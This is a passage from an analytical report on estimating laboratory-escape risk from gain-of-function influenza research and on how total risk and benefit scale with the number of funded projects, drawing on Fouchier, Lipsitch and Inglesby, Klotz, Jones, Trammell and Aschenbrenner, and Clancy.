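The estimated risk at a small laboratory depends heavily on whether infections are counted per laboratory, per person or per hour worked. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret studies, works at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, where ten people had access to the facility. Fouchier's *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* gives rates for the same four US infections per laboratory and per person with access, based on an average of 292 laboratories and about 10,000 people. For a ten-person site, the rate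 per laboratory implies a 0.2% chance of an infection each year, and the rate per person implies 0.06%. The hourly rate from NIAID would imply about 9% for ten full-time workers.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015) favors measuring exposure by hours of work rather than by the number of people with access, because some of those people spend far less time in the laboratory than others. Hours are a better measure, but this doesn't establish that risk is proportional to them. Testing whether it is would require comparing accident rates in laboratories of different sizes.

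Human error is a reason to expect risk to rise with the hours spent handling a pathogen. More handling gives people more opportunities for mistakes such as spills and needlesticks, whether they work in one building or ten. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) concluded in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* that human error dominates laboratory risk. Their firm had assessed, for the US government, the risks of altering influenza and coronaviruses. In their scenarios, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to the alarm for a failed exhaust fan than the fan was to fail. The error rates came mostly from aerospace and nuclear power, since the firm found only one source that had measured them in biological laboratories.

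Other accidents may depend more on the number of sites. Lipsitch and Inglesby note that in three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff sent material out of high containment, mistakenly believing it was harmless or free of a dangerous contaminant. If ten small laboratories exchange samples that one large laboratory would have kept in-house, they create more opportunities for this mistake.

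Canada requires laboratories to report exposures, but its figures don't show whether a smaller grant carries a smaller risk. Active licences rose from 835 in 2016 to 1,048 in 2022, while *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* records 93 exposure incidents in 2018 and 39 in 2022. Incidents clearly didn't rise along with licences, though changes in reporting or in the amount of work could have hidden a relationship. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* reports 67.5 incidents per 1,000 licences for that year, but a rate per licence cannot separate the effect of adding a laboratory from that of adding staff to an existing one.

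The United States had even less evidence. GAO, the auditor for the US Congress, reported in *High-Containment Laboratories* that no federal agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had or what their combined risk was. Ritterson and Casagrande could estimate only relative risks, because nobody had collected the data needed for absolute ones. Current evidence is therefore consistent with most values of q between 0 and 1.

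### What a larger programme can buy

A large programme may also be able to pay for safeguards that small ones cannot afford, which is a reason to concentrate funding. These safeguards can involve a lot of equipment. According to Fouchier, staff at Erasmus MC handle the virus through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets, where low pressure draws air inwards if there is a leak, and electronic alarms monitor the equipment. Staff also work in pairs with animals, keep their H5N1 vaccinations up to date, and take antiviral drugs after any incident.

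Fouchier assumed that the physical barriers and working practices cut the risk of infection at least tenfold. Vaccination cut the remaining risk to about 35% of its previous level, and drugs cut it again to about 20%, so the safeguards together lowered the risk roughly 140-fold. If one laboratory could afford all of them and ten small ones could afford none, the ten together would carry about 140 times the infection risk for the same total hours of work.

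That figure is probably much too high. Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factor of ten arbitrary. They also pointed out that many workers in the historical data already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so Fouchier had counted those benefits twice. Fouchier agreed in his *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"* (2015) that the factor of ten needed further analysis.

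In a model by Cohen and colleagues, testing laboratory workers once a week lowered the chance that an infection would grow into an outbreak of 50 people from 42% to between 20% and 30%, depending on the accuracy of the test and the delay before isolation. Cohen and colleagues report that laboratory managers may consider routine testing too expensive and burdensome for an individual laboratory. If one large laboratory tested its staff weekly and ten small ones doing the same total work did not, the small ones would together carry 1.4 to 2.1 times its outbreak risk.

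Critics and defenders of the ferret research both wanted to limit who could do it. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) proposed a full-time technical staff, quarantine after long shifts and remote sites. In *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time* (2015), Klotz wanted to restrict the work to a few special laboratories. He assumed that 30 laboratories were involved and thought it highly unlikely that all of them would match Fouchier's precautions. Fouchier replied that only slightly more than a handful of laboratories did such work, all with rigorous safeguards. He thought that any laboratory taking part should work under conditions comparable to his.

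Spending more does not guarantee safer work. In *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019), Klotz argued that the large share of accidents caused by human error undermines claims that advanced laboratory design will prevent releases, and that whether more training would help is an open question. In *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*, most of the nine people infected had a high level of education or many years of experience. That could reflect who works in laboratories, since the figures leave out people who were never exposed.

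Ritterson and Casagrande saw a strong safety culture at some of the institutions they visited and thought it probably reduced accidents, but they found little research on how to create one or how much it helps. They proposed spending $5 million a year, about 0.1% of NIAID's budget at the time, on biosafety research and incident tracking.

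## How risk and benefit grow with the number of projects

Better safeguards lower the chance that any one project goes wrong, but a funder must still decide how many projects to support. Whether total risk or total benefit rises faster as that number grows depends on how much harm a disaster does and whether it can happen more than once.

The examples below use illustrative numbers. Severe harm again means more than a million deaths. For simplicity, the examples assume that every triggering event causes severe harm, so the trigger probability p is also a project's chance of causing it. Most set p at 1% to make the effects easy to see, though a typical project's chance of causing severe harm is far lower.

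### The chance of at least one disaster

A project avoids severe harm with probability 1 − p. If n projects are independent, they all avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one causes severe harm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Projects | Chance of at least one disaster | Chance of at least two | Expected number of disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% | 0.1 |
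| 100 | 63% | 26% | 1 |
| 200 | 87% | 60% | 2 |

If each project contributes the same benefit and carries an independent 1% chance of disaster, a hundred projects do ten times as much good as ten, but the chance of at least one disaster rises only 6.6-fold, from 9.6% to 63%. The first project adds one percentage point to that chance and the hundredth adds only 0.37, because in 63% of the cases where the hundredth goes wrong, at least one of the others has too. The chance of severe harm therefore grows no faster than a benefit proportional to the number of projects. At smaller probabilities, such as the one in ten thousand used earlier, the two grow at almost the same rate.

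Each additional project has the same 1% chance of causing its own disaster, so the expected number of disasters, pn, doubles whenever the number of projects doubles.

The formula assumes independence, but projects that share a supplier, a protocol or a mistaken belief may go wrong together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a hundred laboratories have all bought the same faulty filter. If they have, each has a 10% chance of a disaster, and if they haven't, none has any chance of one. Each laboratory's overall chance is still 1%, and the expected number of disasters is still one. But compared with the independent case, the chance of at least one disaster falls from 63% to 10%, while the chance of five or more rises from 0.3% to 9.8%, because a faulty filter would cause about ten disasters on average. A shared cause therefore makes both a disaster-free record and a cluster of disasters more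 likely.

For the same reason, a long run without accidents is weaker evidence of safety when the projects could all fail from the same cause. A hundred independent projects with a 1% risk each would avoid disaster only 37% of the time, compared with 90% for the hundred laboratories with the same filter.

### Harms that can happen again

Suppose each project brings a benefit b, and every disaster costs H in the same units, however many have happened before. One project has an expected cost of pH, so n projects have an expected net value of

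n(b − pH).

With b = 1 and p = 1%, a project has an expected value of 0.5 if the harm from a disaster is 50, and −1 if it is 200. A hundred such projects have an expected value of 50 or −100. Adding more of these projects increases the size of the total but doesn't change its sign, so a funder who judges by expected value and would reject one project should also reject a hundred.

The number of projects starts to matter if each added project brings less benefit than the last, as will happen if the funder picks the most promising work first. Suppose n projects bring a total benefit of 10√n, and each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that does 50 units of harm. Going from ten projects to a hundred then raises the benefit 3.2-fold but the expected harm tenfold. The hundredth project adds a benefit of about 0.5, which equals its expected harm, so the net value peaks there at 50. It falls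 to zero at four hundred projects.

When harms are heavy-tailed, H is hard to estimate because the mean of a capped Pareto loss depends so much on the cap. If α is 0.7 and the smallest harm is one unit, the expected harm from a triggered project is 208 units with a cap of a million units and 1,668 with a cap of a billion. Only one in 16,000 events exceeds a million units, yet these events account for 91% of the expected harm under the higher cap.

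The choice of cap can therefore reverse a funding decision. A project with a 1% trigger probability and a benefit of 10 units has an expected harm of 2.1 units under the lower cap and 16.7 under the higher one, so it is worth funding only under the lower cap. Records of ordinary accidents would not settle which cap to use, because nearly all of the difference in expected harm comes from events they are unlikely to contain.

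### A loss counted only once

It is tempting to multiply the chance of at least one disaster by the cost of a disaster and subtract the result from the benefit. That gives a net value of

bn − H(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ).

With b = 1, H = 200 and p = 1%, a hundred projects have a net value of −27 and two hundred have a net value of +27. Net value is lowest at about 70 projects and turns positive at about 160. A funder who followed this formula would conclude that a programme too dangerous at a hundred projects becomes worthwhile if it doubles in size.

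The result comes from counting only the harm of the first disaster. Under that assumption, once one disaster has probably happened, more projects add benefit and almost no further harm. But a second pandemic kills more people, and two hundred projects cause two disasters on average. Subtracting 200 for each disaster gives a net value of −200.

The formula also does not fit a disaster that can happen only once because it ends everything. Such a disaster would destroy the benefits too, but the formula still counts them in full. Its reassuring result at large n is therefore wrong for pandemics or extinction. The formula suits a narrower class of losses, such as the release of a secret, which can become public only once and may leave the other gains intact.

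### Harms that end everything

If a disaster destroys everything of value, including the benefits of earlier projects, the funder keeps the gains only if every project avoids it. Let V be the value of the world before any funding. The expected value is then

(V + bn)(1 − p)ⁿ.

Each project adds b to what survives and multiplies the chance of survival by 1 − p. As the total grows, each project puts more at stake for the same gain, so there is a best number to fund:

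n = −1/ln(1 − p) − V/b.

With p = 1% and V = 50b, expected value is highest at about 50 projects. At the same p, if V is more than about 99 times b, even the first project lowers the expected value.

The table compares the three calculations, all with b = 1 and p = 1%. Each figure is the change in expected value relative to funding nothing.

| Projects | Every disaster costs 200 | Only the first disaster costs 200 | A disaster destroys everything, with V = 50 |
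|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −50 | −29 | +10.5 |
| 100 | −100 | −27 | +4.9 |
| 200 | −200 | +27 | −16.5 |

Fifty projects raise the expected value of the world from 50 to 60.5 but carry a 39% chance of losing all of that value. Maximising expected value can justify a very large risk when the existing world is worth little compared with what the projects would add.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, studied the same trade-off with years of rapid growth in place of projects. He supposed that advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. If people value consumption by its logarithm, each year of such growth adds 0.1 to wellbeing. Wellbeing starts at 6, since a year of life in the United States is worth about six years of average consumption. The formula for the best number of projects then gives 100 − 60 = 40 as the best number of years. Over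 those 40 years, consumption would rise 55-fold and the chance of extinction would be one in three. If the annual risk were 2%, the formula would give 50 − 60, which is below zero, so it would be best not to start.

Logarithmic utility keeps rising without limit as people get richer, but economists often assume that extra consumption loses its value faster. The coefficient of risk aversion measures how fast, and it is 1 for logarithmic utility. With a coefficient of 2, wellbeing in Jones's example can never rise above 7. The best policy is then 4.5 years of growth with a 4% chance of extinction, which raises expected wellbeing by only about 1.4%. Jones made up the annual risks for illustration, so these figures show how the answer depends on the assumptions, not how dangerous AI is.

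Longer lives raised the acceptable risk much more than extra wealth did. In a version with a single, immediate risk of extinction and a coefficient of 2, Jones found that a risk of up to 4.9% was worth taking for 10% growth. If AI also halved the ordinary death rate, the acceptable risk rose to 29%. Lives saved directly offset lives lost because both are in the same units, while the value of extra consumption has an upper limit. This calculation treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse, because it also prevents future generations, would accept less risk.

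*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, finds the same dependence on risk aversion in a case where the risk of extinction rises with consumption. A planner with a risk-aversion coefficient above 1 would tolerate very little extinction risk, however fast AI made the economy grow. With a coefficient of 1 or less, the planner would tolerate much more, and more still if growth were faster.

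### Research that lowers a risk already there

The calculations so far assume that funding nothing is safe. But a catastrophe could happen even if the funder backs no projects, and vaccine research, disease surveillance and AI safety work aim to reduce that background risk. If such research can also cause the catastrophe, supporting too little or too much of it could raise the total risk.

Suppose the background risk is 10%. Each project cuts whatever remains of it by 0.5% and adds its own chance of catastrophe, p = 0.01%. The total risk after n projects is

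1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.995ⁿ)(0.9999)ⁿ.

The first project lowers the background risk by 0.05 percentage points and adds about 0.01 points of new risk, so it removes roughly five times as much risk as it adds. Later projects each add nearly the same risk but have less background risk left to remove.

| Projects | Remaining background risk | Risk from the projects | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
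| 100 | 6.1% | 1.0% | 7.0% |
| 326 | 2.0% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 9.5% | 9.6% |

Total risk is lowest at about 326 projects, where most of the remaining risk comes from the projects themselves. A thousand projects would almost eliminate the original danger but create a new one nearly as large.

If projects were safer, with p halved to 0.005%, the minimum total risk would fall to 3.2% and the best number of projects would rise to about 460. If p were above about 0.056%, even the first project would do more harm than good. A funder therefore needs to know how p compares with the reduction in background risk.

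Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, used a similar declining curve, in which each additional dollar removes less risk. The baseline assumes that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction over about a decade and that spending could eliminate half of that risk. Counting only the lives of people alive now, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year. Across many combinations of assumptions, the best amount averaged more than 8% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in most of them.

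A rough version of the calculation shows why the shares are so large. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. But the model assumes that safety spending cannot itself cause a catastrophe. If it could, as in the example with 326 projects, the best amount to spend would be smaller.

Background risk also changes the case for slowing research. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) distinguish two ways technology can endanger civilisation. "State risk" comes from living with a given level of technology, such as one where many people can engineer pathogens but few can detect them, and it builds up over time. "Transition risk" comes from developing something new.

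If the danger is state risk, faster progress can lower it. Suppose a dangerous stage of technology carries a 0.2% annual chance of catastrophe. The total chance is 9.5% if the stage lasts 50 years, and 4.9% if progress is twice as fast and it lasts 25. Faster progress helps only if the next stage is safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if the annual risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is eventually certain, however fast progress is.

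Transition risk behaves like the chance of at least one disaster. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, the total depends on how many experiments take place, not on when. Running the same hundred experiments ten years sooner leaves the chance of a disaster at 63%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach the same conclusion using an earlier model by Jones, which they call "Russian roulette". A funder who supports work that someone else would soon have done therefore adds less risk, but also less benefit, than one who supports work that nobody else would have done. Bringing experiments forward can raise the total risk if they are more dangerous when many run at once, perhaps because inspectors cannot keep up.

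Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that wealth makes societies safer. Rich people gain little from more consumption and have more to lose, so they will pay more for protection. Annual risk could then rise as technology advances and later fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the curve economists use for inequality or pollution. In a revised version (2025), they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

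Their argument concerns balanced acceleration, in which protective technology advances as fast as dangerous technology. In their own counterexample, safeguards improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology speeds up. Cumulative risk can then go from finite to infinite, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. Research portfolios seldom balance protective and dangerous technology evenly. A programme that only modifies pathogens resembles the counterexample, and one that only develops vaccines resembles the favourable case.

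The philosopher David Thorstad objected to an earlier version of the model, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone. According to *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper, that version tied risk to consumption, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. If so, a society could become richer without having much reason to expect less danger. The 2024 version makes risk depend directly on technology and on how strictly policy limits its use, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers the objection. The new version still relies on governments choosing safety as they grow richer.

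Slowing down may also delay AI development less than it seems to. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) derives how long AI development takes to reach a milestone when research inputs grow exponentially and developers devote a smaller share of them to capabilities. Suppose the smaller share halves the rate of progress throughout, while growing inputs raise that rate by about 50% a year. A milestone due in four years would then arrive in about 5.2 years instead of eight, because later growth makes up for much of the lost effort.

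### Clancy's estimate for science as a whole

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) quantifies the trade-off for science as a whole. Matt Clancy, then a research fellow at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, compared the world as it is with one that pauses all science for a year. People lose some income and health because of the pause, but it delays by a year what he calls the "time of perils", when small groups become able to engineer pandemics.

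In a thought experiment from the report, a parent knows that the time of perils will begin when their child is born, and can pause science to delay it by a year. In each perilous year, everyone has an extra chance d of dying. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the extra year of danger causes an expected loss of 2d lifetimes. A year of science would improve the grandchild's life by about 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through better health. The expected loss equals the benefit when d is half the sum of those two figures, or about 0.2% a year.

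The full model adds delays, population growth and uncertainty. Clancy assumes that discoveries take 20 years to become technology and another 54 to reach the average person, while an engineered virus could spread worldwide within months. The time of perils starts in about 15 years, so the benefits arrive long after the danger, which weakens the case for science. He also assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much, perhaps because of AI, that past trends no longer apply.

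To estimate the danger, Clancy used a 2022 forecasting tournament in which 170 people debated risks to humanity. Up to 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 14 biosecurity experts answered the relevant questions. The superforecasters' median answers imply that the time of perils adds 0.0021 percentage points to everyone's annual chance of dying, or about 170,000 deaths a year in today's population. The experts' median answers imply an increase of 0.0385 percentage points, or about 3.1 million deaths a year.

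The results below show how much good an average dollar spent on science does, compared with giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The simpler model assumes that science permanently raises population growth. The more realistic model fits forecasts of life expectancy and holds the number of births constant.

| Forecast used | Return in the simpler model | Return in the more realistic model |
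|---|---|---|
| No time of perils | 331 | 69 |
| Superforecasters | 326 | 68 |
| Biosecurity experts | 239 | 48 |

Clancy highlights a roughly 70-fold return, which comes from the more realistic model, and settles on about 60 in the closing discussion. In the simpler model, science stops being worthwhile when the time of perils adds about 0.15 percentage points to the annual death rate, compared with about 0.13 in the more realistic one. The 0.15% rate means about 12 million extra deaths every year, somewhat more than the Economist's estimate of 10 million for COVID-19 in 2021. Even the experts' forecast is about a quarter of the 0.15% rate.

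The average death rate is spread across all years, but most years would have no deaths and a rare pandemic might kill hundreds of millions. To calculate this average from the forecasts, Clancy had to assume typical death tolls, such as 20% of the population for any pandemic that kills between 10% and 99.9%. If pandemic deaths have a tail exponent below 1, as some estimates for epidemics suggest, the average depends heavily on such assumptions about the largest pandemics. The break-even rate does not depend on them, so it is more robust.

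Extinction changes the conclusion because it would also eliminate everything that might come after the present era. Clancy derives an annual extinction risk during the time of perils of 0.00016%, or one in 625,000, from the superforecasters, and 0.023%, or about one in 4,400, from the experts. He then calculates how valuable the long-run future would have to be, measured in years of humanity's present wellbeing, for the extra risk to cancel the benefits of a year of science. In the more realistic model, this break-even value is about 19,000 years with the superforecasters' risk and 95 years with the experts'.

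These thresholds come from comparing the benefit of a year of science with the expected loss from extinction. On the superforecasters' figures, the benefit is worth about 11 days of the whole world's present wellbeing, and a one-in-625,000 chance of losing 19,000 years is an expected loss of about the same size. On the experts' figures, the benefit is about eight days and the chance of extinction is much higher, so a future of less than a century is long enough for the expected loss to outweigh the benefit.

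The value of the future depends partly on the discount rate. If income keeps growing by 1% a year and the population stays constant, a discount rate of about 1.4% makes the future worth 95 years of present wellbeing, while a rate of 0.05% makes it worth 19,000 years. Someone who applied the 1.1% rate that US government guidance recommended for the very long run would therefore reject faster science if the experts were right and accept it if the superforecasters were right.

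Clancy thinks the superforecasters are about three times as likely to be right as the experts. Participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk themselves. Those most worried about AI also gave much higher odds of a catastrophe from causes such as asteroids, which suggests general pessimism. In an older survey, experts expected between 1.2 and 5.4 biological attacks over a ten-year period, and there was apparently one. Clancy acknowledges that the evidence is thin, and none of it tests anyone's ability to forecast extinction. With only 14 experts, their median estimate could also move a good deal if a few people changed their answers.

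Two other possibilities would weaken the case against faster science. The discoveries that make engineered pandemics possible may already be public, in which case a pause would not delay the danger. Science could also end the time of perils by producing defences, so faster progress would shorten that period. Clancy notes that clinical research on COVID-19 grew faster than would be expected from the size of the threat, and that the experts expect engineered pandemics to become less frequent after 2050. He gives each possibility even odds. Combined with a one-in-four chance that the experts are right, this leaves about a 6% chance that neither possibility holds and faster science is not worth the extinction risk.

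A 6% chance can still be decisive if the stakes are high enough. Multiplying it by the experts' extinction risk gives a risk of about one in 70,000 for each year of science. That risk would outweigh 11 days of present wellbeing if the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of present wellbeing, ignoring cases in which faster science makes extinction less likely. Clancy declined to make this kind of calculation because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. He concluded that funders should pursue faster science and lower risk as separate goals, with more weight on faster science.

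Making science better as well as faster doesn't remove the trade-off. The present era has a 2% chance of ending each year, so the time of perils lasts about 50 years on average, and starting it a year early adds about a fiftieth to the total danger. Clancy calculates that a programme that speeds up science by a year must also cut the annual extinction risk by about 2% to break even on extinction, but he estimates that a year's progress would cut it by about 0.26%.

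His figures are for the average dollar of science, and he names gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities, as an exception to the advice to keep the two goals apart. A small field can hold most of the danger. Suppose one field received a thousandth of the money, produced a thousandth of the benefits and was the only one whose progress brought the time of perils closer. Pausing that field would avoid the same extinction risk as pausing all of science, while giving up only a thousandth of the benefits. Even with the superforecasters' low estimate, the pause would be worthwhile if the future were worth more than about 19 years of present wellbeing, compared with 19,000 years for pausing all of science.

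## Laboratory accidents: how often, how large, and the chance of at least one

Clancy made an exception for gain-of-function research because a small field can account for most of the danger. Researchers have also tried harder to estimate the risk of an accident in this field than in any other. Much of this work dates from 2014, when the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. Severe harm again means more than a million deaths. The pandemics in the main estimates kill at least 17 million people, so the chance of severe harm is the chance that an escaped virus starts a pandemic.

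### From four infections to an annual risk

Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the chance that the infection then spreads worldwide. They used an infection rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year, based on four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years. For the chance of spread, one simulation of an escaped influenza strain gave 10% to 20%, and simpler models gave 5% to 60%. Multiplying 0.2% by each end of the wider range gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

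Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate of deaths in a pandemic, about 17 million, assumes that 1% of infected people die. Their highest, 1.6 billion, assumes 60%, the rate among known human cases of H5N1. The article originally gave a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion, which does not follow from its own inputs, and they later corrected it. With the corrected figures, the expected toll is 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year of this work.

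Most of that 800-fold range comes from the fatality rate, which varies 60-fold, and the chance of spread, which varies 12-fold. Nobody can measure either in advance. The infection rate is also uncertain because it is estimated from four events. If infections occur independently at a constant rate, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.05% to 0.5% per laboratory-year.

The infection rate is also biased, in both directions. The four infections happened in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four containment levels, but the 2,044 laboratory-years also include levels 2 and 4 because the CDC had not published separate figures. The true rate for level 3 is therefore higher. But the rate may be too high for laboratories that alter influenza viruses, which mostly use stricter containment than ordinary level 3 and may vaccinate their staff. A virus that spreads between ferrets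 may also spread poorly between people.

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate a 0.05% to 0.6% chance of a pandemic per full-time worker each year, based on an infection rate of about 1% per worker-year in NIAID's own laboratories. The upper end is hard to reconcile with history. If six laboratories with ten full-time workers each had done this work for ten years at a 0.6% risk, the chance of at least one pandemic would have been 97%. At 0.05%, it would have been 26%, so a decade without a pandemic would not be surprising.

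### Ten laboratories for ten years

Klotz and Sylvester estimated the risk from a whole field of research. They supposed that ten laboratories would work on these viruses for ten years, and applied the at-least-one formula to those 100 laboratory-years. If each laboratory has a 0.2% chance a year of an infected worker carrying a virus out, the chance that this happens at least once is 18%.

The worst case uses an escape rate of 2.4% a year, which gives a 91% chance of at least one escape. The rate comes from the first official risk assessment for a livestock-disease laboratory planned in Kansas. The US Department of Homeland Security estimated a roughly 70% chance over 50 years that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and cause an infection.

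This is a poor guide to influenza research because foot-and-mouth virus infects livestock and can leave a site without infecting any worker. In 2007 it reached a British farm on mud that construction vehicles had carried from a leaking wastewater line at the Pirbright laboratory, according to *What do historical statistics teach us about the accidental release* (2020), a post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium. The department also cut its estimate of the 50-year risk in Kansas to 0.11%, which makes the annual risk about a thousand times lower. A committee of the US National Research Council judged the new figure far too optimistic. The episode shows how uncertain such an assessment can be, even for a single building.

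Klotz and Sylvester went on to multiply 91% by 30%, the top of their range for the chance that an escape starts a pandemic, and reported a worst case of 27%. That multiplication allows for only one escape. At 2.4% a year, 100 laboratory-years produce 2.4 escapes on average, and each has its own 30% chance of starting a pandemic. The risk per laboratory-year is 2.4% × 30%, or 0.72%, so the chance of at least one pandemic is

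1 − (1 − 0.0072)¹⁰⁰ = 51%.

Their own inputs therefore give a worst case almost twice as high as the one they published. The shortcut makes little difference when escapes are rare. At an escape rate of 0.2% a year, it gives 5.4% and the full calculation gives 5.8%. If the chance of spread is 1%, the bottom of their range, the risk over the decade is 0.2%.

### Once in 33 billion years

Fouchier replied that these figures did not account for the precautions in laboratories like the one at Erasmus MC. He started with the same US records, in which none of the four infections involved a virus, and lowered the risk estimate step by step.

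| Step in Fouchier's argument | Reduction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No viral infections in 70,000 person-years | – | Infection risk below 1 in 70,000 per person per year |
| Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10-fold | 1 in 700,000 |
| Vaccination | to 35% | 1 in 2 million |
| Antiviral drugs after an incident | to 20% | 1 in 10 million |
| Chance of spread used by Lipsitch and Inglesby | – | 5% to 60% |
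| Vaccinated and treated people shed less virus | 100-fold | 0.05% to 0.6% |
| Quarantine cuts contacts from about 100 to one or none | 100-fold | 0.0005% to 0.006% |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2-fold | 0.00025% to 0.003% |

Multiplying one in 10 million by the highest chance of spread, 0.003%, gives a three in a trillion chance per person per year of an infection that spreads to someone else. Ten people had access to the facility, so Fouchier expected this to happen less than once in 33 billion years. He called the risk negligible, since the Earth is only about 5 billion years old. He added that nature had produced an influenza pandemic about every 30 years over the previous century.

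Lipsitch and Inglesby contested nearly every step. They objected first to how the estimate used the absence of viral infections. If an event does not occur in n years of observation, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n per year, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none. Even if all 2,044 laboratory-years had involved viruses at level 3, the upper limit would be 0.15% per laboratory-year, not much below the original 0.2%. Only some of them did, so the limit is higher. Lipsitch and Inglesby also pointed out that workers in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and Britain had caught infections in or from high-containment laboratories.

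They thought that vaccination and prompt treatment would make a person about five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. They called the 100-fold reduction for quarantine arbitrary. They also found it odd that Fouchier now expected the virus to spread poorly between people, even though the ferret experiments were meant to reveal which viruses might cause a human pandemic.

Treatment and quarantine also depend on somebody noticing the infection. Both fail when nobody does, so multiplying their effects exaggerates the protection. Klotz and Sylvester cite a simulation in which 5% to 15% of escapes go undetected. If 5% do, treatment and quarantine together can lower the chance of spread at most 20-fold. Lipsitch and Inglesby's best guess is that vaccination alone lowers infectiousness 1.7-fold, which would raise the limit to 34-fold, compared with the 10,000-fold reduction in Fouchier's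 calculation.

Records Klotz later obtained from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) suggest that unnoticed exposures are common. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2019, he described 11 laboratory infections reported between 2004 and 2017. In eight of them, neither the infected workers nor laboratory officials knew how the infection had happened.

Klotz had also answered Fouchier in 2015. He accepted Fouchier's infection rate of one in a million per laboratory-year and applied it to 30 laboratories over ten years, which gives a 0.03% chance of at least one infection. Klotz assumed that an infection would have a 10% chance of starting a pandemic and that the pandemic would kill 140 million people. That gives 4,200 expected deaths, or 14 per laboratory per year. He argued that no ethics board would approve a study expected to kill 14 people a year.

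Klotz's calculation, however, uses Fouchier's chance of infection but not his chance of spread. Using both gives an expected toll of about one death for all 30 laboratories over the decade, so most of the disagreement over deaths is about what happens after an infection. Fouchier objected that Klotz had given no reason for using 10%, and that a pandemic killing 140 million people would be far worse than those on record. But he conceded that his own tenfold reduction needed more analysis, and he accepted two other criticisms made by Lipsitch and Inglesby, that vaccines were not readily available for some types of bird flu and that biosafety measures could not prevent theft.

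### What a forty-million-fold gap means

Fouchier's estimate is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The two differ by a factor of about 2,000 in the chance of infection and about 20,000 in the chance of spread. The average risk depends almost entirely on how likely the higher estimate is to be right, so a figure somewhere in the middle would not be a good guide to the average.

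Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the reasoning. A risk assessment estimates the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility that the report is wrong.

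Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that Fouchier's argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the risk is 0.01% per laboratory-year, the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. The overall risk is then about one in 10 million per laboratory-year, more than 3,000 times Fouchier's figure.

One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that an argument of this kind is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Retraction catches only some of the serious errors. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained mistakes, mostly in rounding or copying. Errors have also appeared in the dispute over ferret research, in the misprinted death toll from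 Lipsitch and Inglesby and the 27% from Klotz and Sylvester. Fouchier's calculation has eight steps, and he conceded that some needed work. If the chance of a serious flaw is 10%, the overall risk is about one in 100,000 per laboratory-year.

Doubt has much less effect on the higher estimate. If there is a 10% chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby are wrong and the true risk is practically zero, their 0.01% estimate falls only to 0.009%. Even a 1% chance that their lowest estimate is right implies about 17 expected deaths per laboratory-year, close to Klotz's 14.

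The same reasoning could give any alarming number too much influence, since even a small chance that it is right would dominate the average. A funder therefore has to base the weight of the higher estimate on evidence. The evidence on infections is fairly good, because laboratories with strict containment have recorded them, but the chance of spread is estimated mostly from models, and nobody knows how well the altered viruses would spread between people.

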